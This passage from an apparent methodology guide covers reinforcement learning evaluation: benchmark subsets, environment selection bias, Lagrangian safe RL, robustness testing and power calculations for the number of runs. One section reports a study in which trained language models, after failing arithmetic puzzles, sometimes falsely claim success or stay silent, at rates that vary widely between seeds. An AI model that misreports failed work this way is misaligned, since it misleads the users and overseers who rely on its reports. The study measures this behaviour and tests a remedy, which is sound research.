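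Adding environments makes a comparison more dependable, but a dozen may still be too few. Omi and colleagues used the tuned results from JumpStart, their study of offline learning, to find out how much the choice of datasets matters. They drew 2,000 random subsets at each of four sizes from the 57 continuous-control datasets and checked whether the winner was the same as on the full set:

| Datasets in the subset | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 |
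|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsets with a different winner | 24.7% | 23.8% | 20.8% | 15.5% |

With 25 datasets, the figure was still about 10%. ACT, which learns to copy short sequences of actions, won overall. But Decision Transformer won by a clear margin on one random subset of ten datasets, and BCQ did so on another subset of 12. Benchmarks of these sizes are common, and the original evaluation of Decision Transformer on continuous control, for example, used 12 datasets.

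Some of these changes matter less than they seem to, because the best algorithms often score close together. However, random subsets also make rankings look more consistent than they would be on a real benchmark, which usually contains related tasks. Omi and colleagues grouped the datasets by the source of the recordings, such as people, scripted controllers or trained agents, and compared the rankings between groups. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the average agreement was about 0.17, compared with about 0.26 for random groups of the same sizes. Twelve datasets from one kind of source may therefore be a worse guide to other sources than twelve drawn at random.

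The most important hyperparameter to sweep can also differ between environments. Across all the continuous-control datasets taken together, ACT was most sensitive to its learning rate. But on several of them, including one in which a robot arm works in a kitchen, the number of actions it predicts at a time mattered more. A sweep of only the learning rate on one of those datasets would have missed the more important hyperparameter.

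### Choosing environments after seeing the results

If a researcher tests a method in many environments and then decides which ones to report, the reported results are biased towards environments where the method did well. Patterson and colleagues describe a researcher with no hypothesis who keeps rerunning an experiment, perhaps in new environments, until their own algorithm wins.

Suppose two methods are equally good on average over 20 environments, but the new method's lead varies between environments with a standard deviation of 0.10. If a paper includes only the ten environments that most favour the new method, the new method's average lead will be about 0.08. Rerunning with new seeds removes the luck that helps a setting win a sweep, but it won't remove this lead, because the new method really is better in those ten environments. The selection wrongly suggests that they are typical,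 and only results from environments that played no part in it can correct that impression.

Changing an environment can have the same effect. Patterson and colleagues imagine someone who finds that DQN does badly at swinging up a pendulum, then adds episode limits and random starting positions until it can learn. The new task may unintentionally favour DQN over other algorithms. They contrast this with a diagnostic environment, which the experimenter builds around a stated problem.

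Leaving environments out can be reasonable if the rule for excluding them treats every method alike. Omi and colleagues dropped environments that all their algorithms solved trivially, since these couldn't distinguish the algorithms. A researcher who wants to show that a method has a specific ability, such as memory, can also restrict the benchmark to tasks that need it. In both cases the paper should state the rule and list the excluded environments, and ideally the researcher should choose the rule before running the new method.

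### Why easy environments make a method look insensitive

In an easy environment, almost any reasonable setting works. *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2026) studied robot policies trained in one physics simulator and run in another. Of the tasks examined, HalfCheetah was the most sensitive to hyperparameters, while results on the simpler InvertedPendulum stayed stable over most of the ranges tested. Stable results from a sweep on InvertedPendulum alone would therefore be stronger evidence that the task is easy than that the method is robust.

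As the previous section explained, adding such tasks to a benchmark lowers the measured sensitivity. It can also raise the average enough to obscure a failure. If six environments in which every learning rate scores 0.9 join the two in the example above, the sensitivity drops from 0.24 to 0.06 and the best shared average rises from 0.565 to 0.82, although the method still scores only 0.35 in environment A. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the loss in each environment as well as the average. In this example, the largest loss is 0.46, in environment A, however many easy environments the benchmark includes.

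## What a stable score leaves untested

A sweep or an ablation gives evidence only about the outcome it measures, usually the return. Training pushes an agent toward behaviour that earns reward and does little to control the rest, so two runs can reach the same score but behave differently in ways that matter to a user. For example, if the reward counts only correct answers, a language model that fails to solve a puzzle earns the same reward whether it admits the failure or presents a wrong answer as correct.

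### Twenty models that solve alike and report differently

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, measured how much a model's tendency to admit failure varies between runs. In their main task, Countdown, the model has to write an arithmetic expression that uses each of four given numbers exactly once and reaches a target. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on examples that included reports of failure. They then applied GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each problem and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The reward depended on success at the task and gave no credit for admitting failure.

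They ran the reinforcement learning stage 20 times, for 300 steps each, with the same procedure and different seeds. For each run they measured the solve rate and the disclosure rate, which is the share of failed attempts that the model acknowledges. (Answers that never finished don't count, and finished answers in an invalid format count as undisclosed failures.) The table shows the lowest and highest rates in this experiment and three others:

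| Experiment | Runs | Solve rate | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, different seeds | 20 | 0.340–0.490 | 0.257–0.903 |
| OLMo-2 1B, different seeds | 20 | 0.375–0.492 | 0.072–0.903 |
| Qwen 1.5B, same seed, different rounding | 6 | 0.327–0.463 | 0.186–0.848 |
| Qwen 32B, asked to report failures | 8 | 0.302–0.619 | 0.056–0.628 |

In the main experiment, the standard deviation of the disclosure rate was 0.189, about 3.9 times the solve rate's 0.048. The average disclosure rate fell only slightly, from 0.677 before reinforcement learning to 0.628 after it, because ten runs ended above the starting level and ten below. Reporting only this average would suggest that training had barely changed the behaviour. When the models didn't admit a failure, they either ended without comment or falsely claimed success. They made false claims after 9% to 28% of failures, depending on the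 run.

If disclosure rates follow a bell curve with this spread, two runs of the same method will differ by about 0.21 on average, compared with 0.05 for the solve rate. In an ablation with one run per version, a component could therefore appear to have a large effect on disclosure purely by chance, even if one run was nearly enough to compare solve rates.

### Rounding errors and later sampling

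Feng and colleagues then looked for the smallest change that could alter a run's outcome. They kept the seed and data the same and changed only how the computer divided each batch into smaller pieces. In exact arithmetic, this would not affect the update, but adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding. Disclosure ranged from 0.186 to 0.848 across six such divisions. When they reran one of them five times with the same division, every rerun matched the original bit for bit. This is much more direct evidence of a rounding effect than Lin and colleagues had for their share-picking agents.

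The runs can also diverge late in training. Feng and colleagues saved the complete state of a run at step 150 and continued it ten times, changing only the random sampling of later answers. In the most extreme of eight such tests, final disclosure ranged from 0.112 to 0.880. The median standard deviation across the eight tests was 0.10, about half that of the 20 complete runs.

One possible cause of the variation between runs is that GRPO assigns credit to a whole answer. If a model fails and then admits it, training makes the admission less likely along with the failed attempt. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, shielding the admission from this penalty raised disclosure by 0.19 on average. But follow-up experiments with up to 20 pairs didn't show that shielding reliably reduced the variation between runs. The penalty probably affects how often models disclose failures, but it doesn't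 explain why the runs differ so much.

To test whether admissions of failure are a special case, the researchers added the phrase "Thanks for the question." to the training examples, with nothing in the prompt to determine when the model should use it. After reinforcement learning, its frequency ranged from 0 to 0.90 across runs. They then added a rule that the model should begin with the phrase if the prompt ended in "Marker: A" and omit it if the prompt ended in "Marker: B". All 20 runs followed the rule perfectly at step 150, and 19 still did at step 300. Use of the same phrase can therefore be stable or unstable, depending on how firmly training establishes when to use it.

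It isn't always obvious in advance which behaviours will stay stable. The researchers also trained the model to produce an irrelevant sentence about a copper kettle after failures, and this behaviour stayed fairly stable, but admissions of failure did not. They list predicting the unstable behaviours as future work. For now, anyone who depends on a behaviour that the reward leaves out has to measure it in several runs.

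### A remedy, and what it costs

Feng and colleagues reduced the variation with a method they call anchoring, which penalises the model for drifting from its starting policy, but only on failed answers in a valid format. On Countdown with the 1.5B model, anchoring cut the standard deviation of disclosure from 0.189 to 0.089.

Anchoring also slowed learning, and models that have learned less have had less chance to diverge. The researchers therefore compared the anchored models with an earlier checkpoint of the unanchored ones that had the same average solve rate. The standard deviation at that checkpoint was 0.139, so slower learning could account for about half of the reduction. They chose this comparison after seeing the results and say that it doesn't fully separate the two effects. On a second task, finding the shortest path between two points, anchoring reduced the variation by about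 70% and lowered the solve rate by about 0.08.

Limiting the anchoring penalty to the end of the answer, where the report appears, produced no detectable benefit. Limiting it to the failed reasoning roughly halved the variation but lowered the solve rate by about 0.06. The model also learns the task from that reasoning, which may be why stability and learning conflict.

The conflict disappeared in one larger experiment. In 19 pairs of runs with a 7B model, anchoring cut the standard deviation of disclosure from 0.28 to 0.09 and raised the solve rate by 6.9 percentage points. False claims of success fell from 27% to 14% of failures, and silence about failures fell from 21% to 2%. This is strong evidence for that model on Countdown, but one combination of model and task isn't enough to conclude that the conflict generally disappears at larger scales. Solve rates also varied more between the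 unanchored 7B runs, so the contrast between a stable skill and an unstable behaviour is weaker there.

The 32B experiment has the same limitation, since solve rates ranged from 0.302 to 0.619. Its models were told to report failures but not specially trained to do so. An automatic detector put disclosure between 0.056 and 0.628, but a correction based on blind reading of the answers put it between 0.173 and 1.000. Both ranges are wide, so the variation is real, but the level of disclosure depends heavily on how the researchers measure it. Smaller experiments with the Gemma and Phi model families didn't find such large variation. The study establishes that a stable solve rate can accompany very unstable disclosure, but not how common this is in deployed systems.

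### The Lagrange multiplier as a price

Disclosure varied partly because no part of the objective mentioned it. Constrained reinforcement learning does include a second outcome, a safety cost such as time spent in a forbidden area. The goal is to maximise return while keeping the expected cost below a limit $d$. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual approach, which combines both outcomes in one objective:

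$$\text{objective} = \text{return} - \lambda(\text{cost} - d)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier, the amount subtracted from the return for each unit of cost above the limit. Suppose the limit is 25, a reckless policy has a return of 50 and a cost of 35, and a careful one has a return of 44 and a cost of 25. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the reckless policy scores higher, 45 to 44. With $\lambda = 1$, the careful one scores higher, 44 to 40.

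Nobody knows the right price in advance, so most methods adjust it during training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\text{cost} - d)\bigr)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it. The step size $\eta$ is a hyperparameter, and a sweep over $\eta$ or over fixed values of $\lambda$ changes both return and cost. A plot of return alone omits the cost, which the multiplier is meant to control.

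The penalty also reacts late, because it rises only after a violation. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) explains that an agent can therefore swing between unsafe and overly cautious behaviour. The paper measures how often violations occur throughout training and how quickly the agent gets back below the limit. The cost at the end of training wouldn't show these swings, which matter a lot if the agent learns on a real machine.

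### A level return with a changing cost

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough sweep of the multiplier in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 on eight simulated tasks, with ten seeds for each, and plotted return against cost. On Point Circle, a navigation task, return rises very little once cost exceeds about 20. The sensitivity curve for return would therefore be nearly flat across the multipliers that produce those higher costs, even though the cost changed substantially.

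They also compared a well-chosen fixed multiplier with two automatic rules. One is the simple update above, and the other, called PID control, also responds directly to the size of the current violation. These are some of their results with a cost limit of 25, with standard deviations across seeds:

| Task and method | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Point Circle, fixed multiplier | 45.16 ± 1.06 | 4.75 ± 3.93 |
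| Point Circle, PID control | 46.10 ± 0.96 | 23.37 ± 6.63 |
| Walker2d, simple update | 3,128 ± 77 | 22.64 ± 5.61 |
| Walker2d, PID control | 3,132 ± 82 | 29.82 ± 12.71 |

On Point Circle, the returns differ by 2% and the costs by a factor of about five. On Walker2d, the returns are almost identical, but only the simple update has an average cost within the limit. (With ten runs each, the difference in cost on Walker2d could still be chance.)

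Variation between seeds is also easy to miss. For PID control on Point Circle, the standard deviation is 2% of the average return but 28% of the average cost. If the costs follow a bell curve, about 40% of runs exceed the cost limit even though the average meets it. Spoor and colleagues warn that a method with a good average can still produce runs that break the limit, and ask whether people should train with a stricter limit than they need.

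Measuring only the cost would be equally misleading, because an agent can satisfy a safety limit without having learned anything useful. On the four-legged Ant, where the limit was also 25, the fixed multiplier had an average cost of 0.52 but an average return of −2,602, while both automatic rules had returns above 3,300.

A coarse sweep can miss the useful multipliers. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried five fixed multipliers on a drone task, with cost scaled so that the limit is 1. Under one of the limits tested, the costs were 18.18, 16.52, 2.47, 0 and 0. The cost fell from more than twice the limit to zero between neighbouring multipliers, and the paper reports that overly large multipliers sacrifice reward.

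*LOCU* (2026) varied the settings of PID control on a task with several safety limits and found that only a narrow range kept the costs fairly steady near those limits. The paper suggests that the robustness reported in earlier tests with a single limit can weaken when several limits affect the same policy.

A proof about predicted cost can't replace measuring the actual cost either. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) use a multiplier to make a trained policy avoid actions with a high predicted cost. They prove that raising the multiplier never increases the expected predicted cost of the next action if the agent's history stays the same. But different actions lead to different histories, so they caution that the cost of a whole episode may not fall. In their experiments, the method reduced the average cost in all five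 environments, but the average final return fell in four.

### Reliable training and robust policies

Another outcome missing from most sweeps is how the trained agent copes when its surroundings change. Training is reliable if repeated runs produce good agents, and a policy is robust if a finished agent keeps working under new conditions. Here are invented returns for five runs of two methods, with each finished agent tested under normal conditions and then with extra friction:

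| Method and test | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, normal conditions | 80 | 81 | 79 | 80 | 80 |
| P, extra friction | 30 | 32 | 29 | 31 | 28 |
| Q, normal conditions | 81 | 80 | 10 | 82 | 79 |
| Q, extra friction | 76 | 75 | 8 | 77 | 74 |

Suppose method P trains reliably but produces policies that perform poorly when friction changes. Method Q fails in one training run out of five, but changes in friction barely affect its successful agents. A sweep under normal conditions would favour P. However, someone who can train several agents and discard the failures should prefer Q if friction may change.

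*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes 23 algorithms, 17 of them designed for some kind of robustness. The full evaluation covers 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance, including changes in friction or gravity, noisy sensors, altered actions, delays and moved goals. The researchers trained each algorithm with five seeds, froze the resulting policies, and tested each for 20 episodes per condition.

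In the main comparison of 14 robust and six standard algorithms, the robust group scored higher at every level of disturbance. Scores were normalised so that 100 matches a fixed reference return for each task. As disturbance increased from the mildest level to the strongest, both groups' scores fell and the robust group's lead shrank from 10.3 points to 5.1. Chen and colleagues note that this lead reflects the strength of the underlying algorithms as well as the robustness techniques built on them.

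Methods designed for one kind of disturbance sometimes did best against other kinds too. A version of SAC that trains under randomly varied physics did best against changed physics, as intended, but also against delayed actions. A version of PPO designed for corrupted observations did best against disturbances to both observations and actions. Testing disturbances one at a time also doesn't show how well a method handles several at once. When Chen and colleagues combined several, even the strongest methods fell below half their normal scores. A claim that a policy is robust therefore needs to specify the disturbances and their sizes.

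In their results for a robot arm that opens a drawer, two methods both achieved 99.6% performance, but one kept strain on the robot's joints within the safety limit in 84% of episodes and the other in none. The second method had trained under varied physics to make it robust, but this didn't protect against joint strain, which its objective left out.

### A small gap can mean a weak agent

Researchers can also sweep hyperparameters to see how well finished policies transfer. *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* did this with two physics simulators, MuJoCo and PyBullet, which handle contact and friction differently. It trained four algorithms on four robot tasks in each simulator, then tested the policies in the other. Each combination of algorithm, task and simulator had 100 settings with three seeds per setting, for a total of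 9,600 models, each trained for 100,000 steps.

The study measures the generalisation gap, which is the return in the training simulator minus the return in the other simulator, and concludes that higher learning rates and lower discount factors tend to improve transfer, though the SAC algorithm is a partial exception for learning rates. A model fitted to the results was then used to predict the best and worst settings. Tested settings close to the predicted best, which used the A2C algorithm, had an average gap of −133, so agents did slightly better in the simulator they hadn't trained in. For tested settings close to the predicted worst, which used SAC, the average gap was +1,224.

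These gaps support the study's claim about how much return changes between simulators, but they don't show which agent a user should choose, since an agent that learned nothing could have no gap at all. Suppose an agent trained with one setting has a return of 300 in the training simulator and 280 in the new one, while an agent trained with another setting has returns of 3,000 and 1,500. The gap is 20 for the first agent and 1,500 for the second, yet the second agent's return in the new simulator is more than five times as high.

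The A2C setting has a discount factor of about 0.82, which gives the agent an effective horizon of only five or six steps and may be too short for a walking robot. The study's table of best and worst settings lists the gaps without the two returns, so a reader can't tell whether the recommended agents transfer well or are equally mediocre in both simulators. Plotting the return in the new simulator beside the gap would show which, without more training.

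### Matching the outcomes to the claim

Before accepting that a method is reliable, a reader should list every outcome the claim depends on and check that the researchers measured each one over the same runs and settings. For a delivery robot, the list might include reaching the destination, staying below a collision limit, and doing both when the floor is wet. If the paper sweeps ten learning rates but reports collisions only at the default, the sweep can support the claim that the robot makes its deliveries across those rates, but not that it makes them safely.

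Separate averages for each outcome also don't show how often the outcomes occur together. If eight runs in ten reach the destination reliably and eight in ten stay below the collision limit, anywhere from six to eight of the ten do both. Researchers can report the share of runs that meet every requirement, or plot each run as a dot with return on one axis and collisions on the other.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) comes close to this in a sweep of a Lagrangian baseline. Its table gives the return and the total number of safety violations for every combination of cost limit and multiplier step size, averaged over three seeds. Among the settings that solved the task, the researchers chose the one with the fewest violations, which rules out an agent that is safe only because it does nothing.

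Results for individual runs would still have helped. In one row of the table, the average return falls from 0.607 to 0.405, 0.203 and 0 as the step size increases. Those averages and their standard errors are consistent with three, two, one and zero successful runs out of three, which would be another case of returns splitting into two groups. The average number of violations in the middle two cells may therefore combine successful and unsuccessful agents, but a user needs to know how many violations the successful agents commit.

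If an important outcome is missing, researchers who saved their trained agents can often measure it without training again. They can report violations during training only if they logged them at the time, because those can't be recovered from the trained agent.

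## How many runs, settings and environments a study needs

The number of runs a study needs depends on how much results vary between runs, how small a difference matters, and how many comparisons the researcher makes. The usual three to ten runs can reveal a large effect on a task where results vary little, but they are far too few to establish many of the differences reported in ablation tables.

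### How often small studies get the order wrong

Patterson and colleagues measured the risk with the four algorithms and six small environments from their cross-environment benchmark. They ran every setting 250 times in every environment and treated the resulting order of the algorithms as correct. They then simulated 10,000 papers, each of which drew far fewer of those runs, picked the best setting for each algorithm in each environment, and ranked the algorithms. This is the share of simulated papers that got the order wrong:

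| Environment | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

Ten runs were plenty on Cartpole, but on Acrobot even 30 runs put the algorithms in the wrong order more than a fifth of the time, so the number of runs needed depends on the task. Some of these errors come from tuning, because researchers who use few runs may also choose the wrong hyperparameter setting to compare. In the table, swapping two nearly equal algorithms counts as much as a larger mistake.

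In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah with the same hyperparameters and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A significance test averaged over the whole of training gave a p-value (the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there is no real one) of 0.0016. But there are 126 ways to choose five runs from ten, and the most lopsided split will usually look significant, so the experiment shows that five runs can mislead but not how often they do.

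Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, estimated how often statistical tests find a difference between two groups of runs of the same algorithm. They repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of DDPG on HalfCheetah, so any difference a test found was a false positive. With five runs per group, a bootstrap test gave false positives about 10% of the time, twice the intended 5%. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, gave them only slightly more than 5% of the time. They advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. Patterson and colleagues generally prefer the bootstrap, but they also needed about 20 runs for it to work on Puddle World, so the two recommendations conflict mainly for small samples.

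Finding the best of many algorithms takes far more runs than detecting one large effect in an ablation. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared eight algorithms on 14 classic environments, treating the results of about 334,000 runs of each algorithm in each environment as the ground truth. They concluded that bootstrap intervals for general benchmarks are unreliable with fewer than 100 runs per algorithm and environment, and that finding the top algorithm can take hundreds or thousands.

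Extra runs also can't correct a biased comparison. CURL and DER were originally scored in different ways, and their ranking reversed when Agarwal and colleagues scored both in the same way.

### Calculating the number of runs

Suppose an ablation compares a full method with a version that lacks one component, and that scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 20 points. Before training, the researcher chooses the smallest loss worth detecting and the chance of detecting it, which is called the power. For 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of runs per version is roughly

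$$n = 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\delta$ is the loss to detect. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

| Loss to detect | 20 points | 10 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs per version | 16 | 63 | about 250 |
| Pairs of runs, if paired scores have a correlation of 0.5 | 8 | 32 | 126 |

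Halving the loss quadruples the number of runs. (The formula is slightly optimistic for small samples, where the exact answers for a 20-point loss are 17 runs or 10 pairs.)

With five runs per version, the ablation can reliably detect only losses of about 40 points or more. An observed difference must reach about 29 points to be statistically significant. If the true loss is 5 points, the ablation will nearly always fail to detect it, and a significant result will exaggerate it almost sixfold.

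The same arithmetic applies to language models. If a model's accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points across runs, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per version, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes about 98.

A researcher who trains ten agents and tests each for 100 episodes has ten independent results, not 1,000. Krishnamachari calls treating the episodes as independent "pseudoreplication" and warns that it can make confidence intervals more than ten times too narrow. The simplest remedy is to reduce each run to one number before calculating anything else.

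The standard deviation is the hardest input to get right when calculating how many runs a study needs, and researchers usually estimate it from a small pilot study. Colas and colleagues show that a five-run pilot underestimates it by 6% on average and can easily be 40% too low. In their example, an error of that size cuts the calculated number of runs from 17 to 7. They recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot and then more runs than the formula gives. For a large effect, the pilot would then need more runs than the study itself, so it makes more sense to run each version 20 times from the start.

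### Skewed and two-peaked scores

Rare failures increase the standard deviation, so a study needs more runs. In the earlier Cartpole example, a new component raised the share of successful runs from 30% to 40%. Detecting that improvement with 80% power would take about 350 runs per version.

Patterson and colleagues conclude that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim, and that even 30 can be too few if the scores are heavily skewed. Intervals that make fewer assumptions about the shape of the distribution still require many runs. On Puddle World, the bootstrap needed 30 runs to distinguish DQN from another algorithm, while the more conservative sample Bernstein interval needed as many as 1,000.

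### Pairing runs

In a paired design, each run of the full method is matched with a run that lacks the component but shares some of the same randomness, such as the starting positions. The researcher then analyses the difference within each pair. If paired scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the study needs $(1-\rho)$ times as many pairs as an unpaired study needs runs per version, so a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs.

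Two versions of an agent may start in different places even when they are given the same seed. Patterson and colleagues describe two agents on Puddle World, one with an extra part in its neural network. Setting up the larger network uses more random numbers, so if the agent and the environment share one generator, the two agents start in different places. Using a separate generator for each solves this.

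Even so, the two versions soon take different actions and their experience diverges. Feng and colleagues got very different language models from rounding differences alone, so a correlation of 0.5 may be optimistic. Researchers should estimate the correlation from their first pairs of runs. If it is zero, they have lost almost nothing by pairing.

Krishnamachari applies the same idea to hardware. Each machine should run every version, in random order, so that a slow or faulty machine doesn't affect only one version.

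### Why a non-significant loss isn't a zero loss

Colas and colleagues compared two ways of adding exploration noise to DDPG, with five runs of each. The averages were 3,523 and 4,905, but the difference was not significant under Welch's test. They calculated that a study of this size would miss a true difference that large 51% of the time. With ten runs of each, the difference was significant, so it would have been wrong to conclude from five runs that there was no difference.

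With a standard deviation of 20 and five runs per version, an observed loss of 5 points after removing a component has a 95% confidence interval from a gain of 24 to a loss of 34. The component could be harmful, useless or one of the best parts of the method.

Showing that a component is unnecessary, like showing that a sensitivity curve is flat, requires a tolerance set in advance. If the tolerance is 5 points and the component has no effect, ruling out a loss of 5 points with 80% power again takes about 250 runs per version. A tolerance of 20 points takes only about 16, but few people would call a component unnecessary if removing it might lower the score by 19 points.

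### Several comparisons at once

An ablation with five components usually involves five tests. If none of the components matters and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding at the 5% level is

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$$

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so each of the five has to reach 1%. Detecting a 20-point loss with 80% power then takes about 50% more runs, 24 instead of 16. Holm's version is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 1%, the next with 1.25%, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

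The tests in a leave-one-out ablation aren't independent, because they all use the same runs of the full method. If those runs scored high by chance, every component will appear useful. Giving the full method about twice as many runs as each reduced version is therefore worthwhile when there are five components.

Even with these corrections, it is a mistake to rank components by how much removing each one lowers the score without testing the differences between those drops. *YouRA* (Woo, Lee and Huang, 2026) illustrates this, although it studies a research agent that writes machine learning papers rather than a reinforcement learning method. The study removed four components in turn and compared scores over 30 combinations of ten tasks and three language models. Each score was the average of four AI judges' ratings on a scale from 1 to 10.

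| Component removed | Loss | p-value after Holm's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Access to outside tools | 1.13 | below 0.001 |
| Persistent record of the research | 1.13 | 0.004 |
| Independent controller | 1.12 | 0.003 |
| Learning from failures | 0.87 | 0.007 |

All four losses are significant, but when Woo and colleagues compared them with each other, all six corrected p-values were 1.000. They rightly conclude that each component contributes and that the data don't support ranking them. The 30 combinations are different tasks and models rather than repeated runs, so the tests also don't show how much scores would vary between runs of the same task.

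Woo and colleagues also describe the contributions as separable, which is harder to accept. The losses add up to 4.25 points, but the full system averaged 4.57 on a scale that starts at 1, so removing everything could lower the score by at most 3.57. If the losses are accurate, the contributions overlap, but the losses are noisy enough that the discrepancy could be due to chance.

Ranking losses by size is just as demanding in reinforcement learning. With a standard deviation of 20 points, it takes 16 runs per version to detect a loss of 20 points and 28 to detect a loss of 15. Showing that the first loss is larger than the second takes about 250 runs per version.

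### Environments and settings are samples too

More runs make the result more precise for the environments in the study, but not for others. Suppose removing a component lowers the score by 10 points on average, and the true drop varies between environments with a standard deviation of 15. With five environments, the 95% interval for the average drop is about ±19 points, even with unlimited runs in each. With 20 environments, it is about ±7. This assumes that the environments resemble a random sample of the tasks the claim covers. Benchmark environments rarely do, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

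A researcher who wants to make a claim about five particular environments should use extra computation for more runs in each one. If the claim is about similar tasks in general, it is usually better to add new environments.

Researchers can sample settings in the same way. They could state a range for every hyperparameter, draw 30 settings at random and train once at each. If none of those runs fails, the clean-record formula from the section on failed runs gives an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. The failure rate here is the chance that a random setting and a random seed together produce a failed run, which is close to the risk a new user faces. This tests robustness with little compute, but it gives only a rough idea of which hyperparameter causes any failures.

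### Three ways to spend a budget

The table compares plans for studying a method with three components, nine candidate settings and five environments. The last column shows the smallest loss that each plan can detect in one environment with 80% power, assuming a standard deviation of 20 and no correction for multiple comparisons.

| Plan | Calculation | Runs | Detectable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full factorial | 8 versions × 9 settings × 5 environments × 10 seeds | 3,600 | 13 points at one setting |
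| Leave-one-out, one setting | 4 versions × 5 environments × 10 seeds | 200 | 26 points |
| Leave-one-out, tuned | 4 × 9 × 5 × 3 seeds to tune, then 4 × 5 × 30 seeds to evaluate | 1,140 | 15 points |

Of the three designs, only the full factorial can show whether two components do the same job, or whether a component matters only at certain settings. Its figure of 13 points is low because each comparison averages over the other two components. Interactions are harder to detect. An interaction between two components would have to be about 25 points to be detected at a single setting, compared with about 8 when the researcher averages over all nine settings. Much of the budget also goes on settings that nobody would use.

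The 200-run plan supports a claim about how much performance drops in these environments when a component is deleted and nothing else changes. That is what a user who won't retune needs to know. The plan can't show how much of the loss retuning would recover, or what would happen at other settings.

The 1,140-run plan supports a claim about what a component adds after tuning. If the researcher chooses one setting of each version for all five environments, they have 15 runs per setting to compare. Tuning each environment separately leaves only three runs per setting, so they will pick a poor setting more often. Three seeds per setting are also too few to support a claim that the method is insensitive to its hyperparameters.

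For many papers, the best tradeoff between evidence and compute is probably the tuned plan plus ten more runs of each reduced version in every environment, using the full method's setting. With these 150 extra runs, the paper could report both the loss from deleting a component and the loss that remains after retuning. The total would be 1,290 runs, about a third of the full factorial.

Patterson and colleagues' experiments show why it helps to concentrate runs on the final comparison. Tuning the algorithms separately for each environment, with ten runs of every setting, took about 2,208 hours of processor time and often ranked them in the wrong order. Tuning with three runs, choosing one shared setting for each algorithm and running it 250 times in each environment took 1,762 hours. The second plan always ranked the algorithms correctly by their average over all six environments, although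 its results for single environments were less consistent.

### When each run is too expensive to repeat

If each run takes 20 minutes, 1,290 runs would take less than a day on 20 processors. A full-length Atari run can take five days, and 1,290 of those would occupy one processor for almost 18 years. A team that trains large language models may only be able to do one or two runs, and could reasonably object that these sample sizes are unrealistic.

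That limits what the team can claim, but the experiment is still useful. The team can do the full study on smaller models or simpler tasks, then use the full-scale runs to check the main prediction from that study. Obando-Ceron and Castro's small-scale version of the Rainbow study shows how much small experiments can reveal. But a component's effect can change with scale or training time, so the small study alone doesn't support a claim about the large model.

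Another option is to make a narrower claim. Jordan and colleagues advise researchers who can't do enough runs to present benchmark results as examples of what can happen rather than as a ranking. They also suggest an experiment that needs only a single run. The researcher pauses training, saves the agent's complete state, changes one component, trains briefly and measures the effect, then restores the saved state and tries another change. All the versions share the same history, which removes a lot of noise. The experiment measures only short-term effects at that point in that run, so it could miss a component that matters only early or late in training.

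The third option is to publish the score and learning curve of every run, so that other teams can add their own. *Open RL Benchmark* (2024) calls for sharing data, code and experimental details in this way. Five teams with three runs each could pool 15 runs if they all used the same code. Pooling runs from different implementations can be misleading. Henderson and colleagues tested three implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with networks of the same size, and the average returns were 1,939, 834 and 205.

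### A reporting checklist

| What the paper reports | Claim it permits |
|---|---|
| Number of complete runs per version, and an interval for each difference | Removing this component changes the average score by this much, in this set-up |
| Every run's score, with a definition of failure and an interval for the failure rate | A single run fails about this often |
| A tolerance chosen in advance, and an interval that excludes larger losses | This component is unnecessary here, to within the tolerance |
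| Number of comparisons, with a correction | These particular components matter |
| Tests of the differences between losses | One component matters more than another |
| Number of settings tried for each version, and final scores from new seeds | The loss remains after this much tuning |
| Stated ranges, and results from settings drawn at random within them | The method usually works when several hyperparameters change together |
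| Every environment tried, and separate results for those not used in tuning | The method works on new tasks similar to these |
| Return, safety cost and any other outcome that matters, from the same runs | The method meets all of these requirements together this often |
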